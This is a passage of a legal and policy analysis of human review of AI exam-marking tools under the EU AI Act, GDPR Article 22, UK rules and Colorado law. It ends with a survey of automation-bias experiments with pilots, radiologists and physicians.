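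The Omnibus also lets institutions refer in their rights assessment to sections of their data protection impact assessment that already cover the same points. EDRi notes that the rights assessment was kept despite pressure to weaken or remove it, but worries that this shortcut could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. That worry seems reasonable for marking, because an assessment focused on who can access students' scripts could easily overlook whether markers have time to read them.

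Colonna doubts that universities have the expertise or resources to assess the full range of risks, especially when a tool serves a goal like efficiency. She also finds no concrete guidance on how to assess a tool's effect on teachers' discretion, and warns that the assessment could become a "procedural checkbox".

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, students have the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the student must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law, including data protection law, doesn't already provide it.

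A final degree mark would probably qualify. A useful answer would tell the student what the tool proposed, what the marker did with the proposal and why the work received its mark. "A member of staff reviewed the result" would not be enough, since it explains neither the tool's role nor the mark. A manual on this right commissioned by the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) includes a section on responding to requests.

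Article 86's start date is unclear. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 a university could argue that no marking tool legally counts as high-risk. Students at a private college that uses an older, unchanged tool may have to wait much longer, because the exemption for such tools covers the whole Regulation except its bans.

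### Whether "necessary support" includes time

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the time an overseer needs. If the law protects that time at all, it most likely does so through the words "necessary support" in Article 26(2).

There is a good argument that the support Article 26(2) requires for human overseers includes enough time to do the work. The article lists competence, training and authority separately, so support must add something to them. A marker who knows the subject, understands the tool and is free to change the mark still can't do much in thirty seconds per essay. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, and a deployer could defeat this by giving a capable marker an impossible workload. EU courts also tend to interpret rules to achieve their purpose, which favours including time.

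A vendor could instruct markers to read each script in full before seeing the proposed mark. Deployers have to follow the vendor's instructions, so the university would have to allow enough time for this. Vendors have a commercial reason not to write such instructions, because saving time is a large part of what they sell.

A university that wanted to contest a requirement on review time could start with Article 26(3). Under that provision, the duties to follow instructions and assign overseers are "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities, and staff hours are clearly a resource. The university could add that legislators set numbers when they wanted them, such as two people for biometric identification, six months for logs and a 48-hour limit for authorising certain police searches. It could also fairly object to being fined for breaking an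 unwritten time limit.

Article 26(3) protects the university's freedom to decide how to implement the oversight measures that the provider indicated, but it assumes that the university does implement them. The university can choose between six markers for two days and three markers for four days, for example, but it probably can't allow so few hours that nobody could carry out the measures.

Support is therefore better read as including enough time for the review that the provider's instructions describe. But this minimum isn't a specific number of minutes. An authority could act against a university whose markers clearly couldn't have opened all the scripts, but it would struggle to prove a breach where markers had five minutes and needed ten.

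The Act contains even less about how many errors reviewers should catch. The provider must disclose the tool's accuracy, but nobody has to measure how accurate the tool and the marker are together. Unless the provider's instructions call for such a test, a university could follow them exactly and never find out whether its markers correct any of the tool's errors.

### What the Act expects of teachers

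Colonna mainly objects that the Act leaves the teacher's role unclear. The institution is formally responsible for oversight, but in practice teachers will do it. Many trained in teaching and research and may lack the technical knowledge to supervise software. She expects that "support" will often mean more training and help with reading instructions, which takes up more of teachers' time.

She also argues that checking automated grades could take as long as grading by hand, while teachers lose the insight into students' learning that they get from marking. This is a prediction in a legal analysis, not a measurement. It is plausible if teachers reread every script, but much less so if they check only a sample.

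Colonna's point about professional judgement is stronger. Someone who periodically checks a grading system for bias may be supervising the software well, but they aren't making an academic judgement about any particular student's essay. EU education policy treats teachers as professionals who make such judgements, and Colonna fears that oversight will reduce this judgement to a formality. The tool may also gradually change how teachers assess work, so that they supervise it using standards they partly learned from it.

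She expects people to blame the teacher who approved a grade if it turns out to be biased or wrong. She describes teachers as a moral and legal "crumple zone", absorbing the impact of decisions made by opaque systems and institutions under pressure. The legal part needs some qualification because the deployer is the university, so a regulator would normally pursue the university and not the teacher. But a department could still blame the teacher who approved the grade.

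Colonna's proposed remedies include codes of conduct for education, and oversight duties that take account of what institutions can manage. Some universities see less of a conflict. *Practical Considerations on the EU AI Act*, the University of Zurich's preliminary notes on its own grading project, found that the Act's requirements "align well" with keeping a person in the loop. The notes don't cover how long that person would need for each exam.

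### The oversight standard and the promised guidance

A technical standard could fill some of these gaps. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the high-risk requirements. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, reached public consultation in 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

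The draft standard is unlikely to specify how much time a university's markers need for review. DIN describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and not specific to any sector. It may well improve the screens that vendors build. Colonna, writing before the draft appeared, worried that authorities would check whether a vendor had followed the standards but not whether oversight worked in a classroom or exam office.

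Official guidance could be more useful to schools. A European Commission list of planned documents, available through the parliamentary information exchange IPEX, includes guidelines on the high-risk requirements, guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, and a template for the rights impact assessment. The amended Act requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines and to pay particular attention to local public authorities and the sectors most affected. The Commission could use these guidelines to state whether support includes time. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, so they don't answer that question.

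### Fines and complaints

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties on providers and deployers. The maximum for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for smaller ones. Member states write the detailed penalty rules, which can include warnings and other non-financial measures, so the fines a public university could face will depend on its country.

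National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them under Article 85. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a chatbot company sold its own essay-marking system, the AI Office would usually supervise the company, while a national authority would supervise the university that used it.

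### A 600-student exam

Suppose a public university buys a new tool in early 2028 to propose marks for a 600-student economics exam that counts towards the degree. Assuming the university counts as a public authority, the main duties are as follows:

| When | Who | What they must do | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Vendor | Build in or specify oversight measures, and write the instructions | 13, 14 |
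| Before | Vendor | Assess conformity, sign the declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool | 16 |
| Before | University | Register its use, and reject the tool if it isn't in the EU database | 26(8) |
| Before | University | Assess the impact on fundamental rights and notify the authority | 27 |
| Before | University | Choose suitable markers, and train and support them | 4, 26(2) |
| Before | University | Tell students about the tool (the Act sets no exact deadline) | 26(11) |
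| During | University | Follow the instructions and supply suitable scans | 26(1), 26(4) |
| During | University | Monitor the tool, and suspend and report it if it presents a risk | 26(5) |
| During and after | Vendor | Correct a tool that doesn't comply | 16 |
| After | University | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 26(6) |
| After | University | Explain the tool's role to students who are entitled to ask | 86 |

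The markers don't appear in the "Who" column. The Act requires others to equip them for oversight, but any personal duty to read the scripts carefully would have to come from their contracts or the university's exam rules.

Suppose the university gives four markers 150 scripts each and one working day of seven and a half hours. That is three minutes per script, including the time to open it, read it and enter a mark. The university could complete every row of the table on paper with this schedule. In its impact assessment, it has to state how long and how often it will use the tool and how it will carry out oversight, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to state the time allowed per script. An authority that objected would have to argue that three minutes wasn't the "necessary support" for the review described in the vendor's instructions, which would be difficult if the vendor had written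 only that a marker should "review" each proposed mark.

A student who gets 68, two marks short of a First, asks for an explanation. The university replies that the tool proposed 64 and that a marker raised it to 68 after reviewing her answer. She asks how long the review took. She could reasonably argue that explaining the tool's role includes giving the review time, because a mark depends more on the software after a three-minute review than after a twenty-minute one. But the university may not know, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to record how long a marker spent on a script.

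## When human review counts as real under data protection law and exam rules

The economics student with 68 could also turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if nobody had any real involvement in it, so the length of the marker's review matters here too. If three minutes was too short for the marker to form a view, the university may have had no right to issue the mark.

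In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant. A final degree mark or a refused place would almost certainly meet the third condition, but a comment on a practice essay would not. It is less clear whether a mark for an assignment worth a tenth of a module would meet it.

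Exam scripts fall within the GDPR's scope. In Nowak (C-434/16, 2017), a case brought by a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, the Court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The Court doesn't appear to have ruled on Article 22 in a case about marks, so applying the article to marking means reasoning from cases about credit scoring.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a university can infringe it even if no student objects. The three exceptions are for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. None suits marking well. A university that has always used human markers would struggle to show that its contract with students makes automation necessary. Consent must be free, and a student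 who has to accept machine marking to get a degree has little real choice. A country could pass a law authorising automated marking for a national exam, but students must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Recital 71 of the GDPR also states that a solely automated decision of this kind "should not concern a child". Recitals aren't binding, but a school that let software set a fourteen-year-old's final grade would need a good justification for going against this one.

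### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA groups people with others who share their characteristics to predict whether they will repay loans. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the Court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy for not disclosing which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. A vendor of marking software could similarly argue that its product only proposes marks and that the teacher decides.

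The CJEU rejected this argument and read "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays "a determining role", as it did here. The German court that referred the case said banks refused a consumer's application in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that the agency could otherwise escape the rules by calling its score preparatory, and that the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

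The Court treated the "solely automated" condition as met because SCHUFA had produced the score automatically, and then asked how strongly the bank relied on it. It didn't examine how carefully anyone at the bank read the applications.

### A machine mark that staff nearly always confirm

Suppose software proposes marks for 1,000 final-year essays, and staff change the degree class of only 20. A student has two ways to argue that Article 22 covers her mark. She can say that staff confirmed it without meaningful review, so the university's own decision was solely automated. Or she can rely on SCHUFA and say that the proposed mark was already the decision, because the final mark nearly always follows it.

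A later court might limit SCHUFA to cases with three parties, which would exclude a university that runs its own marking software. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection when one organisation produces a score and another uses it. A university that does both is responsible for both steps, so a student can send it both her complaint and her request for information. However, the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" doesn't obviously depend on the number of parties.

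The ruling fits better when a separate company does the scoring. If a test company's software marks an applicant's English essay, and universities reject nearly everyone below a certain score, the company is in much the same position as SCHUFA and would itself need one of the three exceptions.

A high confirmation rate can also mean that the software is accurate, since people who read every essay carefully would then still confirm most of its marks. The rate means little unless it is compared with how often staff and software agree when staff can't see the proposed mark. In the British psychology assignments that Corsi and colleagues tested, the models' average mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark at most 63% of the time. If reviewers using a similar tool left the class unchanged on 98% of essays, they would probably be following the tool on about a third of them. Part of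 the difference might be reasonable tolerance, since a marker who would have given 71 can accept 68 as defensible, but tolerance is unlikely to account for all of it.

A university that has never made this comparison is in a weak position. The GDPR's accountability principle requires an organisation to be able to show that it processes data lawfully, so the university can't wait for the student to prove that nobody read her essay.

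### What the university would have to explain

Where Article 22 applies, the student can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to pay. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, gave CK information suggesting that her credit was very good, and claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

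The Court held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that relies on trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

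For an essay, the Court's suggestion might mean telling a student that the software would have proposed 67 instead of 61 if she had discussed the evidence against her thesis. A university could find this out by running altered versions of the essay through the software. It would have a much weaker case if it asked a language model to justify the mark and forwarded the answer, because such explanations are unreliable.

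The judgment is less helpful to a student whose marker did a genuine review, because the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions under Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap, since it also covers decisions that people make using a high-risk system's output.

### The regulators' tests

Neither judgment settles how much a person must do to take a decision outside Article 22, though regulators have tried to. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised guidance from itself and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under this guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. They must take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and weigh and interpret it.

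A stricter test applies when someone uses their right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. The Board's guidance, which the ICO quotes, calls for a "thorough assessment" by someone with the authority and capability to change the decision. Colonna writes that courts and regulators have read Article 22 to require instructions and trained staff, so that reviewers can evaluate the software's output critically.

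A review is meaningful if the person doing it has the competence, authority, information and time to change the result, and forms a view of the case. The regulators' criteria cover all of these except time. Time is arguably implied, because nobody can weigh up an essay they haven't had time to read. That argument surely holds for a thirty-second review, but it doesn't settle whether five minutes is enough.

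### Why the AI Act treats the same reviewer differently

Suppose a French university gives its markers twenty minutes per script, and they read every essay and form their own view. Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, so the university doesn't need one of the three exceptions, and students lose the special rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The GDPR's general rules on fairness and accuracy still apply. Under the AI Act, the tool remains high-risk and human oversight is still required.

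If the markers click through the batch without reading, Article 22 applies again, and the marks are unlawful unless the university can rely on an exception. The university may also have breached its oversight duty under the AI Act, depending on what the vendor's instructions required.

Under the GDPR, a university gains a lot by being able to say that a person made the decision, and a student can rarely check whether this is true. The AI Act doesn't offer that advantage. Colonna describes the GDPR's more stringent demands as reinforcing the AI Act's flexible ones. They do when a review is a sham, but they probably add less when it is genuine but rushed, because a regulator would have to decide how rushed a review can be before the reviewer no longer counts as involved.

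Until the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, EU students mostly have to rely on the GDPR anyway.

### The UK's rewritten rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

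The definition's wording is stricter, but its effect is less so because regulators already required real human involvement. The reform makes a bigger change to decisions made without that involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Data protection law now allows an English university to let software set coursework marks without a reviewer. The university still needs a lawful basis, and it must tell students about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the mark.

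The strictest remaining limit applies to special category data, which includes information about health, religion and political opinions. A student may well reveal such information in a personal essay, so a university would have to ask whether the software's mark is partly based on it.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March 2026, is the most detailed account of what the new test requires. "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. It lists "awarding grades" among the things that may affect someone significantly. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

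- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects real human review of every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. If software marks 600 scripts and a senior examiner re-marks 60 of them, the other 540 marks are solely automated. The same would be true of the marks for easy scripts in a system that sends only the hard ones to examiners. Exam boards control the quality of human marking largely by sampling, but on the ICO's view, sampling a machine's marks doesn't make the unsampled ones human decisions.

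Human involvement must also come at the right moment. An examiner who helped design the software, or an assistant who only uploads the scripts, doesn't count. The reviewer has to step in before the university applies the decision, so a good appeals process after the results doesn't count either. The ICO makes an exception of sorts for simple rules that a person has set in advance, such as a shop's rules on which payment cards to accept, because it doesn't consider the system to be making the decision. A multiple-choice answer key seems similar, but software that judges the quality of an essay doesn't.

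The ICO also wants organisations to record how a person was involved. This is close to what the economics student asked for, although the draft doesn't mention how long the involvement lasted. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which introduces the same guidance, promises a statutory code of practice based on that guidance. The ICO could address workload in the code.

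### What the ICO found when recruiters reviewed scores

The ICO has already applied its test to a task that resembles confirming machine marks. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, it looked at employers whose software scores each candidate's suitability. The evidence suggested that the software did more than support the employers' decisions, though most of them believed that was all it did, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose who went through. Managers concentrated on the candidates with high scores, and the ICO frequently saw signs that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the others.

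In the ICO's case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and an overall rating of red, amber or green. She has been trained to review every candidate, but she studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person with full access and authority made them.

A marker with 150 scripts could easily do something similar. She might read the essays close to a grade boundary and confirm the rest after a glance. Some students in the same exam would then have a human decision and others an automated one, and their certificates would not show which. If the software had wrongly placed an excellent essay in the middle of a lower grade, she would probably not catch the mistake.

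The report is qualitative, so it can't show how common this is among employers. Marking also differs from hiring, because a marker has to return a mark for everyone, while a recruiter mainly needs to find a few good candidates. But the ICO criticises employers for being unable to show how they had limited over-reliance when managers faced "a high volume of applications". That is the closest any of these regulators comes to treating workload as a legal problem.

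### Ofqual's ban on AI as sole marker

UK data law might let an exam board automate its marking, but Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, does not. In September 2023, it told all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and certify qualifications, that using AI as a sole marker doesn't comply with its rules (Ofqual, 2024). A sole marker is a person or system whose mark stands without any other marker's judgement. People may be sole markers, and in A-levels they usually are.

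Ofqual's first reason was that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Its second was a concern that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. That concern depends on evidence and could weaken as the software improves. The first reason would still hold even if software marked more accurately than people, unless Ofqual changed its rules.

The Gateway Qualifications notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes the definition of an assessor behind the requirement: "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to judge what level a learner has reached. Gateway, an awarding organisation, applies the ban both to work it marks centrally and to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

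The ban covers AI but not every kind of machine marking. Ofqual doesn't regard computer-based marking as AI if human experts have clearly set the marking rules and the system can't adapt beyond them. This allows automated multiple-choice tests, and presumably software that gives a point for "oxygen" and its listed misspellings.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, at the request of three government ministers. Its stated aims now include enabling "safe AI driven innovation and growth" and keeping regulation proportionate. The tone is warmer than that of the 2024 precautionary principle, but the substance seems to have changed less. BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, posted a notice on its website, *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, containing what appears to be Ofqual's own announcement that the regulatory approach "remains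 the same". Awarding organisations would be unwise to treat the new tone as permission to drop human markers.

The ban is less clear about marks that a person merely confirms. Under Ofqual's definition, an assessor makes judgements about the learner's work, and someone who accepts a number without reading the answer hasn't made one. The page introducing the working paper by Williamson describes the forbidden use as AI being "the sole mechanism for determining a student's mark", which also puts the focus on what produced the mark. An exam board could argue that the software and the person who clicked were both markers, but on this reading the software is still the sole marker of any script whose mark was accepted without the answer being read. Neither the definition nor the 2024 policy sets out how much judgement a reviewer must exercise, so an exam board has to work this out for itself.

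Ofqual takes a similar position on cheating. In December 2023 it told awarding organisations that using AI as the only remote invigilator was unlikely to comply with its rules. Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* reports that Ofqual's later advice treats detection tools as evidence that should not settle a case alone, because they produce false positives and false negatives.

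### Academic judgement at universities

Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees. A student in England or Wales who has been through her university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, however, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The student can argue that the university ignored its own rules, but not that her essay deserved a higher mark.

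*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a comment piece by Jim Dickinson on the higher education news site Wonkhe, argues that universities could lose the protection given to academic judgement if they let software mark. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and doesn't accept that every judgement an academic makes qualifies. Its draft new rules describe it as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. If no expert formed a view of the essay, the mark may not be protected. The OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark, since that is a question of fact.

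In a related OIA case from July 2025, a business student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the university denied it. The university won because the marker could describe marking the dissertation, and the OIA accepted that this description could outweigh a detection tool's result. Wonkhe points out that the marker's description would be different once AI was officially part of marking.

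Suppose a marker says that the software proposed 58 and she saw no reason to change it. A university could reply that deciding to leave a mark alone is also an academic judgement, and that she had the expertise to make it. This argument would be convincing if she had read the essay, but much less so if the marking platform's logs showed that she had it open for only twenty seconds.

This argument comes from a comment piece, and the OIA has not yet adopted it in the case that Wonkhe describes, though it follows fairly naturally from the OIA's own definition. Even if the student won, she might get less than she hopes, because the OIA would still lack the expertise to decide what mark the essay deserved. The obvious remedy would be for the university to have an academic mark it properly.

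### Two American approaches

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, a broad state law on AI passed in 2024, covers "consequential decisions", including those that significantly affect whether someone gets an education opportunity or a place at an institution. It applies when AI makes the decision or is a substantial factor in it, so having a person sign off doesn't exempt the tool. In this respect it resembles the AI Act more than the GDPR. Whether a final exam mark is an "education opportunity" is debatable.

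Under the 2024 text, a person who receives an adverse decision can obtain the reasons, correct inaccurate personal data and appeal. The appeal must allow human review if technically feasible. Legislators later postponed the start date from February to June 2026 and continued to debate changes, so a college in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on these details.

Reviewing only contested decisions greatly reduces the workload. A university that couldn't give twenty minutes to each of 600 scripts might manage it for 30 appeals. But it only helps students who suspect a mistake, and a student whose essay deserved a First may have no reason to doubt a respectable 64.

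Texas uses partial human review for its STAAR state school tests. When the Texas Education Agency introduced automated scoring of written answers in December 2023, it planned for human scorers to handle about a quarter of the responses, including those where the software had low confidence. Families can also request a rescore. England's rules would not allow this arrangement for a regulated qualification, because software alone marks the other three quarters. Under the ICO's draft, those scores would be solely automated, and the safeguards would apply if the scores significantly affected pupils.

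### The regimes compared

The table uses the regulators' guidance where the legislation itself is silent. The Colorado row describes the law as passed in 2024.

| Regime | Trigger | Who must review | What the reviewer must be able to do | Is review time mentioned? | Student's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Someone with authority and competence | Weigh up the recommendation and go against it | No | An explanation, human intervention and the right to contest; a complaint to the regulator or a court |
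| EU AI Act | A high-risk purpose, such as proposing final grades, even if a person decides | People whom the deployer assigns, with competence, training, authority and support | Understand the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it | No, though "necessary support" may include it | An explanation under Article 86; a complaint to the national authority |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A trained person with discretion and authority | Consider the relevant data and change the decision before it takes effect | The ICO's draft covers when review happens, but not how long it takes | Information, representations, human intervention and the right to contest; a complaint to the ICO |
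| Ofqual's rules | AI marking in regulated qualifications in England | An assessor, who must be a person | Judge the learner's level against criteria | Not in the 2024 policy | A review of marking and an appeal through the exam board |
| OIA, England and Wales | A student's complaint after the university's own procedures | An academic expert, if the university wants to rely on academic judgement | Form an expert view of the work | Not in the OIA's definition | A complaint about facts or procedure, but not about the merits of an academic judgement |
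| Colorado, 2024 text | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | A person, on appeal and if technically feasible | Reconsider the adverse decision | No | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal; only the state attorney general can enforce the law |

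## Experiments on automation bias in aviation, medicine and public administration

All these rules rest on the assumption that a competent person who is free to change a result will notice when it is wrong. Psychologists began testing that assumption with pilots in the 1990s, and other researchers have since tested it with doctors, recruiters, bank staff and civil servants. People often did better with a machine's help than without it, but much worse on the cases the machine got wrong. In some experiments they largely ignored the machine's advice.

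### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge or the map called for it. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid got 88 right, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers told the students that the aid was fallible but the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could check the aid with little more than a glance.

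A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The students did this on an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The omission result is the stronger evidence because it compares two groups on identical events. The 65% has no such baseline because students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

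Students who had the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A university that tracked only the overall accuracy of its reviewed marks could see a similar improvement without noticing that its markers had become worse at spotting what the software missed.

The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind trust in the aid doesn't explain these errors very well. But students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

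Professional pilots also showed automation bias. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone wasn't enough reason to shut down an engine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a reason for caution about a marker's own account of how she reviewed a script, which is close to the kind of evidence the OIA accepted in the dissertation case.

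Mosier and Skitka's team tried to make pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several other remedies. Some students had a co-pilot, and half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither change reduced either kind of error, nor did telling students that they must check every instruction. Students whose training explained commission and omission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

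This is discouraging for the AI Act's clause on awareness of automation bias. A permanent warning above each proposed mark would probably have little effect. Proper training might help markers question the marks they see, but there is less reason to think it would help them find a problem that the software did not flag.

Some people make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence, some because they look at it and discount it, and some because they look at it without taking it in. A marking platform's logs could show who is in the first group, but people in the other two would look the same as careful readers.

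### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Reading a mammogram is closer to marking, because the reader has to place each image on a scale. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

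| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the system's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 is also very high for a medical product. The gap between the two columns overstates the harm, since the correct suggestions presumably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone.

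In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked alone, then used a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions six weeks later. The team published the results in July 2026. On cancers the tool had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

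False alarms did not do the same damage. When the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. They seem to have looked at the marked region and dismissed it. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had ten readers and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 test cases, but the omission errors resemble those in the simulator.

False alarms can still mislead beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI annotations. Of the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the annotations but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

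Expertise seems to protect people best when the software points to something specific that they can inspect. It helps less when the software points to nothing or, as in Dratsch's experiment, rates the whole image. A proposed essay mark likewise rates the whole piece of work.

### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the tool, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The model's age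 matters little here because the researchers planted the errors. The effect appeared even though the doctors had more AI training than many markers are likely to get and were free to ignore the tool.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model made by itself. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. After answering, each physician saw the model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then revise their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model was wrong in about one in eight decisions.

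In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a different one. The physicians abandoned their right answer in 17 of these cases, and in 15 of the 17 they had judged that at least one source supported the model's answer. When they saw no support, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. The physicians were therefore evaluating the evidence rather than always deferring to the model, but the evidence misled them.

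Marking tools could cause the same problem by quoting the essay or the mark scheme to justify a mark, because a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the mark is wrong.

Other evidence on explanations is more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, in which radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they gave their own judgement first, they revised it towards the wrong advice in 33.9%. Adding heatmaps, which highlight parts of the image, roughly halved both rates. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased advice. This is compatible with Pesapane's results, since radiologists shown heatmaps still followed wrong advice about half as often as those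 without them. The benefit may not extend to a language model's written reasons for a mark, because a heatmap gives a radiologist a place to look.

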